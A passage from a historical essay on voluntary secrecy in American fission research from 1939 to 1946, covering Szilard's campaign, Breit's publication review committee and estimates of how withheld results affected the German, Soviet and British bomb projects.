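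Briggs's committee met again on 27 April 1940 (Smyth gives the 28th). By then a report had reached Washington that a large section of the Kaiser Wilhelm Institute in Berlin was reserved for uranium research. Szilard raised secrecy again. Only Admiral Harold Bowen, who was there as an observer, responded. He suggested that the scientists working on uranium get together and impose on themselves whatever censorship they thought necessary, without government action.

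### Four results held back

Szilard had started by withholding his own work. In February 1940 he finished a paper that calculated in detail how a reactor of uranium and graphite would behave, and concluded that there was a strong possibility of making one work. He sent it to the *Physical Review* and asked the journal to delay printing it until further notice, the procedure he had proposed to Joliot.

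Szilard later said that he also meant the paper to put pressure on the government, which had been silent for months. He took a copy to Einstein, who wrote that the paper would appear in due course if the government did not want to pursue the matter. According to Szilard, this led to another meeting of the uranium committee, which asked him to defer publication. He was therefore using the paper as a threat while keeping it secret, and the threat depended on officials believing that he would publish something he considered dangerous. His secret 1934 patent had a similar double purpose, if Wellerstein is right that Szilard took it out to attract military interest.

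Weart thinks the paper would surely have been a great stimulus to reactor work in several countries. Researchers there would have learned of a promising design, but they could not have been certain from the paper that it would work, because that depended on how many neutrons the graphite absorbed, which the Columbia group was still measuring.

In late April Szilard persuaded Herbert Anderson, Fermi's close collaborator in the fission experiments, not to publish his doctoral thesis, which dealt with how uranium absorbs neutrons. The thesis was already in proof. Anyone designing a reactor needed to know about this absorption, since a neutron that uranium absorbs without splitting is lost to the chain reaction. Anderson was a graduate student with a career to make, the kind of physicist Szilard had in mind when he proposed compensation, but Anderson gave up publication without receiving any.

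Anderson and Fermi had meanwhile been measuring how readily carbon absorbs neutrons. Physicists express this as a cross section, the effective size of the target a nucleus presents to a passing neutron. Carbon seemed the only practical moderator, but it would work only if its absorption cross section was tiny, because a neutron bounces off many carbon nuclei while it slows down. Suppose it bounces 100 times. If the chance of absorption is 1 in 1,000 per bounce, about 90 of every 100 neutrons survive. If the chance is 1 in 100, only about 37 survive, fewer than the 40 that must split another nucleus, so the reaction would die out even with no other losses.

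Anderson and Fermi found that carbon's cross section for absorbing neutrons was extremely small. Anyone who read the published value would have learned that graphite was worth buying by the ton, even if they knew nothing else about the work at Columbia. Szilard suggested to Fermi that they keep the value secret. As Szilard remembered it, Fermi "really lost his temper" and thought the idea absurd.

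Pegram settled the matter by asking Fermi to keep the result secret, and Fermi did so, although he had not changed his principles. In 1939 Pegram had decided that Columbia should publish, and at first he does not seem to have backed Szilard this time either. Weart does not explain why Pegram changed his mind. He had attended the April meeting of the uranium committee, so the news from Berlin may have influenced him. It probably also helped that the measurement belonged to Columbia, so Pegram, as head of the department, could decide without relying on promises from laboratories he knew little about.

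In *Security Classification of Information*, a history of American secrecy rules, Quist calls the carbon measurement probably the most important result the physicists withheld. Though unpublished, it was useful in Washington, where the uranium committee had been waiting for the figure before recommending anything definite. By 15 May Sachs was reporting the good news to Roosevelt's aide. A month later an advisory group that included Fermi, Szilard and Pegram proposed spending about $140,000 on further measurements and on a trial with uranium and graphite. The Columbia physicists still could not promise a reactor. According to a report that Smyth quotes, their experiments that spring left the chain reaction "not definitely proven", though "still further from being definitely disproven".

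The fourth result came from Louis Turner, a physicist at Princeton. In late May he mailed Szilard a copy of "Atomic Energy from U238", a letter he had written for the *Physical Review*, and asked whether he should withhold it. Few people knew the published work on fission better than Turner, who had reviewed nearly a hundred papers on it for another journal in January. He thought his idea was probably too speculative to do any harm, but left it to others to judge.

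Until then uranium-238 had seemed useless. Turner pointed out that in a reactor it would absorb neutrons and change, through a series of steps, into a new element. He predicted that this element, later named plutonium, would undergo fission. Because plutonium is a different element, chemists can separate it from uranium, whereas uranium-235 and uranium-238 are very hard to separate because they behave almost identically in chemical reactions. Without realising it, Turner had described what Weart calls the easiest route to an atomic bomb.

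Szilard wrote back at once that his own paper was secret. This implied an official move to withhold papers, and Turner agreed to ask the *Physical Review* to delay his letter. Szilard was exaggerating. The committee had, by his account, asked him to defer one paper, but it had no policy on anyone else's, and a month earlier Bowen had told the physicists to organise their own censorship. Szilard evidently thought that a colleague would be more willing to join an official arrangement than to do a private favour. He then asked Harold Urey, a chemist at Columbia, to try to set up a committee to regulate publications on fission, which would create the official arrangement he had implied.

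### The discovery of element 93

Szilard or someone close to him was involved in all four cases. Anderson and Fermi worked at Columbia, and Turner wrote because he knew of Szilard's views. Szilard had no such contact with Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson at Berkeley, whose letter appeared in the *Physical Review* on 15 June 1940. They reported that uranium bombarded with neutrons produced element 93, later named neptunium, which they had detected by its radioactivity.

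This was the first step on Turner's route. When a uranium-238 nucleus absorbs a neutron, it becomes unstable uranium-239. One of its neutrons then turns into a proton, and the atom becomes neptunium. A second neutron turns into a proton, and the neptunium becomes plutonium. McMillan and Abelson had shown by experiment that the process began as Turner supposed, and anyone who read their letter could ask what neptunium decayed into.

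They were studying elements heavier than uranium and had not ignored a request for secrecy. As Weart explains, they did not see that their work had any bearing on fission. Neither did the journal's editors, although Turner had written to them about his own letter only two or three weeks before. The help Tate had promised in 1939 concerned work on neutrons from fission, and a letter about a new element would not have looked like such work.

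Up to then the physicists had relied on authors to recognise a dangerous result, or to ask somebody who would. Turner asked even though he thought his idea was harmless, but McMillan and Abelson had no reason to ask. When their letter came out, physicists interested in fission protested, including some in Britain, and Weart thinks the protests helped to settle the argument over secrecy. An author's good intentions were not enough, and someone who knew about all the withheld work needed to read papers before publication.

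### Breit's review committee

Gregory Breit, a theorist at the University of Wisconsin, was already organising this. He had long known Szilard and Wigner, and had become worried about secrecy after lengthy conversations with them. His recent election to the National Academy of Sciences gave him a seat in the physical sciences division of its National Research Council. At a meeting there he proposed a committee to control what American journals published on fission. Smyth dates the proposal to April 1940 and Weart to about the beginning of June. They may be dating different stages, since according to the National Academies' history, Breit proposed the committee in the spring and the Council formally set it up in June.

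Weart (1975), in *Gregory Breit*, took down Breit's memories of the meeting over the telephone. Some members were sceptical, including the physicist Lee DuBridge, who later told Breit that he had been wrong. The meeting chose a committee on publications and made Breit chairman of a subcommittee. Breit had the subcommittee described as dealing with literature on isotopes to avoid mentioning uranium. He probably remembered this correctly, since the Academy's archives list a "Reference Committee on Nuclear Physics and Isotopes" for 1940 and 1941. He was less reliable about the chairman of the main committee. He named Frank Jewett, the Academy's president, but Smyth and the Academy's history name the Princeton mathematician Luther Eisenhart.

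Without waiting for instructions, Breit wrote to journal editors and proposed a voluntary plan. An editor who doubted whether to print a paper in this field would send a copy to Breit, directly or through Eisenhart. Breit would post it to the subcommittee members, collect their comments and tell the editor their decision. The journal could print the paper if they considered it harmless. Otherwise the journal would hold it, and Breit would circulate it to a limited number of people working on the subject. He expected to publish the withheld papers eventually, in a book or some other form, with their original dates and an acknowledgement of their authors' public spirit.

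Much of Breit's plan came from Szilard's 1939 scheme, which had left open who would decide whether a paper was dangerous. Breit's plan gave that decision to named people and relied on journal editors to cooperate. A physicist who disagreed with secrecy might still find that no American journal would print the paper.

The subcommittee's other members were Briggs, Pegram, Urey, Wigner and Jesse Beams, a physicist at the University of Virginia. Breit also kept in close touch with Fermi. Nobody had officially cleared any of these people, and Breit simply trusted them. Breit said he did not add Szilard because there was some prejudice against him. He also had considerable trouble over Hans Bethe, whom somebody in a high position considered unreliable. Szilard had spent five years arguing for such an arrangement and now had no vote in it. He is among the correspondents in the American Physical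 Society's *Physical Review records, 1940-1947*, which include Breit's and Tate's letters on the voluntary restrictions.

Weart writes that physicists ran the procedure with no government participation, which is nearly true. Briggs headed a federal agency as well as Roosevelt's uranium committee, so at least one official read the papers. But nobody on the subcommittee could forbid publication, and an author or editor who refused to cooperate would not have broken any rule.

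A few people had doubts, but the editors and other leading scientists agreed. Lawrence, whose laboratory had just published the discovery of neptunium, told Breit that he would have opposed any such procedure six months earlier, but now felt that "we are in many respects essentially on a war basis". The United States would not enter the war for another year and a half, but German troops were pursuing what was left of the French army. It is hard to tell how much the design of Breit's plan contributed to its success, because the war had made people far more willing to accept such a plan. Szilard's 1939 plan might also have done better if he had proposed it in June 1940.

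Smyth called the arrangement "very successful in preventing publication" and congratulated the country's scientists on their complete cooperation. Weart describes the censorship of American fission research as total within a few weeks. Neither gives the number of papers the subcommittee reviewed or stopped. The National Academies' history gives a figure only for journals. Within a year, 237 had agreed to cooperate, covering every field of research related to defence. Historians name fewer than ten withheld papers and results on fission, including the four from the spring of 1940, but the full number was probably larger.

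Even a complete count of the papers would not show how well the system worked. Smyth says that the number referred to the committee soon fell almost to nothing, because most physicists had gone into war work and stopped writing for journals. TIME reported during the war that the *Physical Review* had gone from two issues a month to one because there was so little new research that was not secret. The system relied on editors to notice doubtful papers, so it could also have missed another letter like McMillan and Abelson's, but this became unlikely once the physicists who might have written one had been recruited to secret projects.

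TIME also reported that the Academy and the Research Council had announced "voluntary censorship" of all American scientific publications, and that atom-smashing research at the University of California was now secret. The physicists could keep their results out of print, but they could hardly hide the censorship itself when more than 200 journals were involved.

McMillan published the first step towards plutonium in June 1940 without hesitation, but habits at Berkeley soon changed. Chemists and physicists there identified plutonium in the winter of 1940 to 1941 and sent their results to the *Physical Review* in early 1941. *Out in the open* (Ball, 2004) describes three papers by Glenn Seaborg, Arthur Wahl, Joseph Kennedy and McMillan, who submitted them on the understanding that nobody outside a small circle would read them until the war was over.

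### From the journals to the Army

In remarks that *Physics Today* printed in 1955, a year after his death, Fermi said that physicists had started the secrecy, not generals or security officers, and that Szilard bore most of the responsibility for this "extremely novel idea". Fermi had opposed Szilard on secrecy from the first day they discussed it, so he had no reason to flatter him. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025), a legal study of how the United States might restrict AI research, quotes Fermi's remark.

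In his interview with Grace, Wellerstein divides the development of secrecy between 1939 and 1943 into stages, each leading gradually into the next. At first individuals censored themselves, as Szilard did in February 1940. Under Breit's plan, journals then handled censorship for the whole community. The government later imposed secrecy under civilian management, and finally the Army took over. Wellerstein considers the campaign for self-censorship Szilard's most important role in the history of the bomb, because it got physicists thinking concretely about security and led to lasting institutions of secrecy. He considers the letter Einstein signed much less important.

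The civilian stage began in June 1940, the same month as Breit's review, when Roosevelt created the National Defense Research Committee (NDRC) to apply science to weapons. Vannevar Bush, the president of the Carnegie Institution, led it. The NDRC took over the uranium committee. Breit, Pegram, Urey and Tuve had seats on the new version, but Szilard, Fermi, Wigner and Teller did not. Briggs did allow Breit to consult Wigner and Teller.

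Bush and his colleagues were professors and administrators who needed the military to share its problems with them, but many officers below the top ranks doubted that academics could keep a secret. As Quist describes, the NDRC set out to reassure them. Its members took an oath of allegiance and required their staff to do the same. Chief investigators signed secrecy pledges. At its second meeting, in August 1940, the committee adopted the Army's and the Navy's procedures for classified documents and chose to follow the stricter one where they conflicted. Breit had trusted people because he knew them, but within a few months key employees needed a security clearance from the service sponsoring the research.

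The NDRC also introduced compartmentalization, the rule that people receive only the classified information they need for their task. Quist shows that civilian scientists adopted this rule about two years before General Leslie Groves took charge of the Manhattan Project, the Army's programme to build the bomb, though many scientists later blamed him for it. The NDRC's secretary said afterwards that the rule had been more rigid than necessary, but that it had probably made the armed services more willing to trust the committee in its early days.

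In 1935 and again in 1939, Szilard had wanted to keep research within a closed circle whose members could all read everything. Breit's plan kept part of this, since withheld papers still went to a limited number of people in the field. The NDRC's compartmentalization rule departed from Szilard's proposals because physicists on the same project could not necessarily read one another's results.

Szilard told a Senate committee in December 1945 that this rule had seriously delayed the bomb. He dated its use on uranium to November 1940, well before the Army was involved. Without it, he said, the Americans would have realised that autumn that they could separate enough uranium-235 for a weapon. They learned it from the British in mid-1941, because British scientists had been free to combine what they knew. He thought the United States would otherwise most likely have had bombs before the invasion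 of Europe.

He could not have known this. His claim depends on two assumptions: that the government would have acted promptly on the idea in 1940, when it had taken four months to provide $6,000, and that the factories would then have been ready that much sooner. In late 1945 he was also campaigning against military control of atomic energy, and the story helped his case. But he gave the senators smaller examples that depended less on guesswork. Colleagues from other sites would come to his office and tell him things he was not supposed to know, asking only that he not tell the Army who had told him. He said they had followed the rules at first but broke them once they saw how much the rules slowed the work.

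Breit thought the rules were too weak. Early in 1942 he took charge of research at the project's Chicago laboratory on fast neutrons, which mattered for a bomb. He resigned in May, partly because he considered the laboratory lax about security, and J. Robert Oppenheimer replaced him. Quist judges that Breit's secretiveness about this research probably helped delay the American bomb. If Breit was too cautious in 1940, it did little harm, because he was deciding what outsiders could read. By 1942 his caution was keeping information from people who needed it for their work.

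The Army took over responsibility for the project on 17 June 1942. Groves insisted on need-to-know, and by February 1943 his organisation had written its own security manual. That year the Office of Censorship, which advised American newspapers during the war, added atomic energy and atom smashing to the subjects it asked them to avoid. Wellerstein (2012) notes in *A tale of openness and secrecy* that this request had no legal force either. Newspapers could ignore it, but anyone who gave them secret defence information could be prosecuted under the Espionage Act. By then most of the physicists who knew anything worth printing were working under military rules, and Breit's voluntary committee, which still existed on paper in June 1945, had almost nothing to review.

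### The end of the war and the 1946 Act

Wellerstein told Grace that the people who set up the voluntary and civilian systems considered them temporary, and even the military planners expected most of the secrecy to end soon after the war. Breit's promise to publish the withheld papers with their original dates would have made little sense if the secrecy had been meant to be permanent.

Tate kept that promise as far as he could. On 5 March 1946 he wrote to Edward Condon, the president of the American Physical Society, that he was sending a group of letters and articles for publication. He warned that they might attract publicity and criticism because they dealt with matters "once regarded as classified" (his letter is reproduced in APS News, 2024). The Berkeley papers on plutonium appeared in April, five years after the journal received them. A footnote gave the original date and explained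 that the letter "was voluntarily withheld" until the end of the war, which was roughly the acknowledgement Breit had offered.

The papers were published with their original dates, but not always in full. In *Secrets*, Bernstein reproduces the note printed with another of the plutonium papers that year, which says that the original had been changed "by omissions" to meet current declassification standards. The few physicists who decided by post in 1940 what to withhold had meant to release it all, but the government ultimately decided which parts to make public.

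President Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act on 1 August 1946, less than five months after Tate's letter. The act created a category called "restricted data", which covered all data on making atomic weapons, producing fissionable material or using it for power, unless the government had declassified it. New information of this kind was secret from the moment it was created, and the penalties for mishandling it included death.

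## What the secrecy changed in the German, Soviet and British projects

Szilard wanted secrecy so that Germany would not get an atomic bomb first. Germany never came close to getting one, though secrecy may not have been the reason. The effect of withholding each result depends on how soon physicists elsewhere would have found it themselves and whether they could have used it.

### The French paper of April 1939

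Weart calls the failure to stop Joliot's second paper disastrous, because it led to officially supported research in Britain, Germany and perhaps the Soviet Union. MIRI goes further, concluding that the paper caused several powers to start nuclear weapons programmes. The dates support a connection. *Nature* printed the paper, which estimated 3.5 neutrons per fission, on 22 April. Two days later Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth, physical chemists in Hamburg, wrote to the German War Office about a possible nuclear explosive. A few days after the paper appeared, Wilhelm Hanle gave a talk at Göttingen on a "uranium burner", and his superior Georg Joos wrote to the Reich Ministry of Education. In London George Thomson, a physicist at Imperial College, went to the British government. By 26 April a minister was asking the Treasury and the Foreign Office to obtain all the Belgian uranium they could.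 The mining company had little left, because it had recently shipped a large amount to America.

Historians disagree about when the German ministry's experts first met. Badash and colleagues give 29 April, a week after the paper, while Popp and de Klerk give 24 April in *The Peculiarities of the German Uranium Project (1939–1945)* (2023). If the experts met on the 24th, the French figure can hardly have prompted the meeting, because Hanle's talk, Joos's letter and the ministry's invitations would all have had to fit into one weekend. The 29th is more plausible, and Popp and de Klerk may have confused the meeting with Harteck's letter, which he wrote on the 24th.

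The Soviet evidence is thinner. Igor Kurchatov, who later led the Soviet bomb project, and some colleagues wrote to the Academy of Sciences about uranium around this time, and Weart suggests only that the French work may have prompted them to write. The physicist Igor Tamm reportedly told students that the discovery meant a bomb could destroy a city within a radius of perhaps ten kilometres.

Even if Joliot had accepted Szilard's terms, only the number of neutrons could have stayed secret, because the first French note was already out. Many people had seen the possibility of a chain reaction before that note appeared. Dunning wrote in his notebook on 26 January that neutrons from fission would make a self-perpetuating reaction possible. At Berkeley, J. Robert Oppenheimer at first argued that fission was impossible. Within minutes of seeing the pulses on Alvarez's oscilloscope, he suggested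 that it would release neutrons, and he was soon talking about bombs. In February he wrote to a friend that a ten-centimetre cube of uranium deuteride "might very well blow itself to hell".

According to Popp and de Klerk, as soon as the French reported neutrons in March, Erich Schumann, the head of research at German Army Ordnance, told his staff to collect everything published on fission. He also had them prepare a section for nuclear physics. Apart from the number of neutrons, Harteck had another reason to write to the army. *Werner Heisenberg and the German Uranium Project* (Kant 2002) quotes him explaining in 1967 that pure science got no support in Germany in those days, and that the War Office had the money.

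Still, physicists who saw that a chain reaction was possible did not always act. Otto Frisch, who had helped to explain fission, did not think of a chain reaction until a colleague in Copenhagen, Christian Møller, suggested it. Frisch then reasoned that uranium deposits would not exist if such a reaction could happen. Physicists at the California Institute of Technology heard the news from Oppenheimer and kept working on light elements. Fewer people would probably have written to their governments that spring without the French figure, which was much more encouraging than Columbia's.

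Keeping the number of neutrons released per fission secret would probably have delayed the German project by only a few months. Groups in Paris, Columbia and Cambridge had all detected the neutrons by late March, and a German group with a good neutron source could have made its own estimate within months. In June Siegfried Flügge, a physicist at the Kaiser Wilhelm Institute for Chemistry in Berlin, published a review of fission research that calculated how violently uranium might explode. Kant writes that the army decided in August, after Flügge's article, to take up uranium more extensively, and Harteck got a favourable reply only on 22 August. Without the number, Flügge would have had a weaker case, but the outbreak of war on 1 September would have given the army a reason to look at fission anyway.

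The months that Germany did gain were not very productive. The education ministry had brought together a group of physicists, later known as the first Uranium Club, who secured some uranium and a ban on exporting it. About ten days before the war, the army drafted the Göttingen scientists at the club's core, took their equipment and started again with a second club.

In Britain the alarm of April had nearly faded by the autumn. Neither Henry Tizard, the government's chief scientific adviser, nor Lindemann believed in a bomb. Research came close to stopping until the spring of 1940, when Frisch and Rudolf Peierls at Birmingham calculated that a few kilograms of uranium-235 would be enough for one. Peierls had worked out how to calculate a critical mass in 1939. He hesitated to publish the method, but went ahead because he was convinced that ordinary uranium would not explode. Werner Heisenberg,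 Germany's leading theorist, apparently did not know the paper when he wrote his own theory of fission energy in December 1939.

### The graphite measurement

Weart makes the strongest claim for the secrecy of 1940. He writes that if Anderson and Fermi had published their value for how readily carbon absorbs neutrons, the course of the war "might conceivably have been changed". On his account, Germany relied on a wrong measurement by Walther Bothe, gave up on graphite and never obtained enough heavy water. *Piles of piles* (2020), a comparison of wartime reactor experiments, also traces Germany's dependence on Norwegian heavy water to Bothe's result. Allied bombers and commandos repeatedly disrupted that supply.

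Some histories place the American measurement, or Szilard's quarrel with Fermi about it, in the autumn of 1940. *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations* (Park, Herzele and Koeth, 2024) dates the experiment to April and cites a written report from September, which probably explains the confusion. Sachs was passing on the result by 15 May, so it was certainly known in the spring. The date affects how much credit Szilard deserves, because in April only his suggestion and Pegram's request kept the result out of print. By September, Breit's subcommittee would very likely have blocked publication.

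Bothe and Peter Jensen made their measurement in Heidelberg in January 1941. They built a sphere of graphite 110 centimetres across, put a neutron source in the middle and lowered the sphere into water. Detectors at different distances from the centre showed how far slow neutrons typically spread before the graphite absorbed them, a distance called the diffusion length. For a weak absorber,

absorption cross section = 1 / (3 × N² × S × L²),

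where N is the number of atoms per unit volume, S the cross section for scattering neutrons and L the diffusion length. Heisenberg's figures implied a diffusion length of 61 centimetres. Bothe and Jensen found 36. Because the length is squared, the absorption came out about three times as strong as expected, at 9.2 millibarns for the graphite (a millibarn is 10⁻²⁷ square centimetres).

Bothe then tested whether the carbon or its impurities caused the extra absorption. He burned 3.6 kilograms of the graphite and measured how many neutrons the 3.3 grams of ash absorbed. If the impurities were the cause, the ash should have absorbed about 25 per cent of the neutrons, but it absorbed about 7 per cent. He therefore concluded that the carbon was the cause and put its absorption cross-section at 7.5 millibarns, compared with the 3 that Heisenberg had predicted. Karl-Heinz Höcker, another member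 of the project, had calculated that neutrons could not multiply if the value was above 7.8.

The missing impurity was boron, which absorbs slow neutrons about 200,000 times as readily as carbon does. Much of it had escaped as vapour when the graphite burned. Hanle suggested this in April 1941, and by March 1942 he had found about seven boron atoms per million in Bothe's graphite, enough to absorb more neutrons than the carbon itself. Park and colleagues put Hanle's figure into a modern simulation and got 7.7 millibarns for the graphite, almost exactly what Bothe's raw data give with the correct scattering value. Bothe's experiment was sound, but he had used a scattering value that was too low, as Fermi had, and had misjudged the graphite's purity from its ash.

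The Americans came close to the same mistake. In early January 1941 Fermi burned some graphite from the Speer Carbon Company, and the ash absorbed less than half as many neutrons as its measured boron content implied. Szilard suspected that the boron had escaped with the gas. Herbert MacPherson, a physicist at the National Carbon Company, thought such a loss would be small, and Bothe reasoned the same way that month. The figure Szilard wanted to hide, Anderson and Fermi's 3.0 millibarns, was close to the modern value of about 3.2, but Park and colleagues think errors in the method brought it that close. When the Americans repeated the measurement in 1942, they got 4.9 millibarns.

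A German who read the figure of 3.0 millibarns in the *Physical Review* would still have learned that Fermi's experiment supported Heisenberg's own prediction, which would have given Bothe a strong reason to look again for impurities. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2022) writes in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* that British physicists also measured graphite wrongly and dismissed it, until the Americans told them of the error. Bothe had nobody to correct him in this way, and he apparently never heard directly of Hanle's results. The army shared reports only on a need-to-know basis, so Germany's own secrecy may have helped to preserve the mistake.

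By February 1942, however, the army knew about the boron. It wrote in its review of the project that carbon's true absorption was probably lower than Bothe's value, but that purer carbon was practically impossible to make. Park and colleagues therefore argue that the Germans rejected graphite for sound material reasons. Heating could drive off most impurities but not boron, so manufacturers had to start with coke that contained very little of it. The Americans found such coke at the Kendall Oil Company in Pennsylvania and had the National Carbon Company process it under the highest wartime priority. German imports of American petroleum coke had stopped in January 1940. Afterwards Siemens, which had supplied Bothe, increasingly used coke made from coal, and the steel industry was also short of coke.

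This argument is persuasive about 1942 but less so about 1940. The army decided that pure graphite was unobtainable, but it had not seriously tried to obtain any. A former Siemens factory director told Heisenberg in 1947 that the firm could have supplied a purer grade for scientific purposes at any time, but nobody had asked. Heisenberg replied that this would probably have been possible if the authorities had been interested enough. They could have become interested if they had seen Fermi's number. But the director was probably thinking of small quantities and of purification by heat, which would have left the boron in the graphite. The Americans had better coke and far more money, and they still did not get a graphite reactor running until December 1942. Publication might well have kept graphite under consideration in Germany for another year or two, but it is hard to see how it would have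 led to a German reactor much before the end of the war.

The Germans had other reasons to prefer heavy water. Höcker calculated that carbon would give about a tenth of the neutron multiplication of heavy water with the same amount of uranium. According to Ord, a heavy-water reactor needed one or two tonnes of uranium and a graphite one about 50. In 1940 Harteck tried carbon in another form, stacking uranium oxide with frozen carbon dioxide, but he could not get enough uranium for a clear result.

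Ord adds that Soviet physicists correctly worked out graphite's merits and published them in the *Physical Review* in 1940, apparently without any rival noticing. If so, rivals might also have missed Fermi's number had it been published. But Ord gives no reference for the Soviet paper, and Weart writes that Soviet scientists did not at first take carbon seriously. The two accounts can be reconciled because Ord says the Soviets believed a graphite reactor would need enriched uranium. A paper with that conclusion would have given a German reader little encouragement to try graphite. The right number did appear in a German journal in 1942, but it did not help the German project. The army's physicist Kurt Diebner published a table of neutron data that mistakenly gave Bothe's value for carbon as 3 millibarns, when the army was already handing the project over.

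### Szilard's reactor paper

Historians have paid less attention to the paper Szilard withheld in February 1940, although it may have contained an idea that rivals took years to find. The simplest reactor design mixes uranium evenly with the moderator, but an even mixture of natural uranium and graphite cannot sustain a chain reaction. In July 1939 Fermi and Szilard each thought of separating the two into layers, and a few days later Szilard thought of a better arrangement, spheres of uranium set in a regular lattice inside the graphite. He finished his detailed reactor calculations seven months later, so publishing the paper would probably have revealed the lattice.

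According to Ord, Soviet physicists considered only even mixtures, and in 1940 they concluded that a reactor needed enriched uranium. They corrected the mistake in 1943, after spies reported that the Americans and British were using natural uranium, and then found the lattice almost at once. In Germany, Heisenberg's group kept to layers until early 1945, but Diebner's group at the army's Gottow research station was already using a lattice of uranium oxide cubes in 1942. The idea was evidently easy to find for anyone with a reason to look, and Szilard's paper would have given them one. It is less clear how much time the paper would have saved the Soviets, because the German invasion of 1941 had made uranium research a low priority, and in 1943 the country had only a couple of tonnes of uranium.

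German physicists seem to have lost little by not having Anderson's thesis on how uranium absorbs neutrons. By January 1941 Bothe and his colleague Arnold Flammersfeld had written a report on how uranium-238 absorbs slow neutrons.

### The plutonium idea

Weart thinks Turner's letter could have been an essential clue for the Germans. At the end of May 1940, Szilard persuaded Turner to withhold it. On 17 July, Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, a physicist at the Kaiser Wilhelm Institute for Physics in Berlin, sent the army a report on obtaining energy from uranium-238. Ord counts this as the German discovery of the plutonium idea. Weizsäcker understood that a reactor could turn uranium-238 into a new fissionable element, but Kant notes that he discussed only element 93, neptunium, and not element 94, plutonium, into which it decays. Physics World describes a draft patent application from 1941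 in which he proposed making element 94 in a reactor. Secrecy therefore gained seven weeks if the discovery is dated to the report, as in Ord's account, and up to a year and a half if it is dated to the patent application.

Neither figure made much practical difference, because nobody could make plutonium in quantity without a reactor. German scientists had isolated neptunium by May 1941 and looked for plutonium, but their neutron source was too weak. Germany never had a programme to produce plutonium. Popp and de Klerk say that there was no work on it at all, which is too strong if "work" includes the search and the patent.

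The British also worked out the theory without Turner's letter, in early 1941, but did not pursue it. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* records that the official British report of July 1941, which did much to convince the Americans that a bomb was feasible, dismissed plutonium and recommended separating uranium-235.

The Soviet Union learned of plutonium from spies in 1943. Its physicists then went back to McMillan and Abelson's letter on neptunium for more details. The letter had been in the *Physical Review* for three years, but nobody in the Soviet Union seems to have seen its importance. They might still have noticed Turner's letter had it been published, because its title mentioned atomic energy, while McMillan and Abelson's letter didn't mention energy or weapons. Withholding Turner's letter may have delayed the Soviets in learning of his idea by up to three years, though they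 could have done little with it for most of that time.

### Why the German project lagged

The German project had fewer than a hundred people, spread over 22 institutes in 12 cities. Popp and de Klerk put its total cost at about two million dollars, roughly a thousandth of what the Americans spent. The staff for Heisenberg's reactor experiments at Leipzig were the physicist Robert Döpel, his wife, who was a lawyer, and one technician. In 1941 the army called up ten of the Berlin physics institute's younger employees, including most of the doctoral students who worked on uranium.

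The German army had decided fairly early that a bomb would not come in time. In December 1939 Heisenberg reported that an explosive would require almost pure uranium-235, and he thought separating it would take an enormous technical effort. After the defeats outside Moscow two years later, Schumann asked whether the work would produce anything useful within about nine months. The army withdrew because it would not. In June 1942, after hearing the physicists' presentations, the armaments minister, Albert Speer, concluded that there would be no atomic bomb during the war and supported a small reactor project instead.

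The Germans were right about how much effort a bomb would take. Building a single uranium bomb took most of the Manhattan Project's money, and Germany could not have afforded it. The Germans also seem to have had a reasonable idea of how much material a bomb would need. Physics World cites a German report that put the critical mass of a plutonium weapon at 10 to 100 kilograms, close to an American estimate of 2 to 100 kilograms from November 1941.

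Popp and de Klerk think that even these problems do not fully explain the German record. They argue the scientists deliberately avoided progress to keep politicians from becoming interested in a bomb. They cite work the scientists never did, such as a serious attempt at a self-sustaining reactor. *Werner Heisenberg and the German Uranium Project 1939-1945. Myths and Facts* (2016) similarly describes Heisenberg as very happy that Speer's decision spared him a moral choice. But a shortage of staff, money and heavy water would have left much the same gaps, and the physicists had good reason after the war to describe their failure as reluctance. On either account, the main causes of the delay were inside Germany, and papers in the *Physical Review* would not have removed them. This supports MIRI's conclusion that Szilard's efforts probably slowed the German project on average, across the ways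 events might have gone, but may not have mattered much.

That conclusion depends on hindsight. In the spring of 1940 nobody in New York knew that the German army would lose interest. Szilard had heard only that a large part of a Berlin institute was working on uranium.

### What rivals learned from missing papers

Withholding papers could also alert a careful reader to secret work. Ord writes that the Soviets realised in 1940 that the United States must be working on a bomb, because the names of prominent physicists and chemists had started to disappear from journals. That date is probably too early. The *Physical Review* was still printing important fission research in June 1940, when Breit's subcommittee was only starting, so by December a reader abroad could have noticed a gap in publication of at most a few months.

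The best-known case dates from early 1942. In the summer of 1940 two of Kurchatov's associates, Georgy Flerov and Konstantin Petrzhak, had reported in the *Physical Review* that uranium nuclei occasionally split without being struck by a neutron. Flerov, by then serving in the air force, searched a university library for responses to the discovery. He found none, and almost nothing else on fission by the leading American physicists. He concluded that their work had become secret, and in April 1942 he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet project. Where this episode is dated to 1940, the date may come from the year of his discovery or the year the Americans stopped publishing.

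Flerov's inference gave the Soviet government a reason to act but no help in building anything. The government also had reports from its spies, so it is hard to say how much his letter added. Work resumed on a modest scale, and in 1943 the project had about 20 scientists and 30 support staff.

German physicists do not seem to have drawn the same conclusion. In August 1945 the British secretly recorded ten of them reacting to the news of Hiroshima at Farm Hall, the country house where they were interned. The blog post *What did the Nazis know about the Manhattan Project* (2013) quotes Hahn and Weizsäcker trying to recall any sign of American work. Hahn remembered scientific material that American collaborators had sent him up to 1940, and Weizsäcker remembered a 1940 letter from an acquaintance who was separating isotopes at General Electric. Neither mentioned the silence that followed. They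 may have taken it for an ordinary effect of the war, since their own journals had stopped printing most fission research in 1939.

The Soviets later learned from a much smaller omission. The first release of Smyth's official history, in August 1945, included a sentence about reactor poisoning, in which a by-product of fission absorbs so many neutrons that the reactor can stop. The Americans had meant to keep the problem secret and removed the sentence from the next release. Soviet readers compared the two versions line by line and inferred from the deletion that the problem was important.

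### Estimated delays

The last column gives rough estimates. For the results that physicists published, it shows what secrecy might have achieved.

| Result | Published or withheld | Who else found it, and when | Likely delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of neutrons per fission | Published, April 1939 | Paris and Columbia measured it separately; Cambridge had evidence of more than one by 23 March 1939 | Secrecy might have held up official projects by a few months |
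| Szilard's reactor calculations, probably including the lattice | Withheld, February 1940 | Heisenberg had a reactor theory by December 1939; Diebner's group was using a lattice in 1942; the Soviets found it in 1943, after spying | About two years for Germany and up to three for the Soviets in finding the lattice; much less in building a reactor |
| Absorption of neutrons in uranium | Withheld, April 1940 | Bothe and Flammersfeld, at least in part, by January 1941 | Months at most |
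| Weak absorption of neutrons in carbon | Withheld, spring 1940 | Heisenberg predicted it in 1939; German and British measurements were too high; the Soviets published in 1940, according to Ord | Possibly a year or two of German work on graphite; probably no effect on a German bomb |
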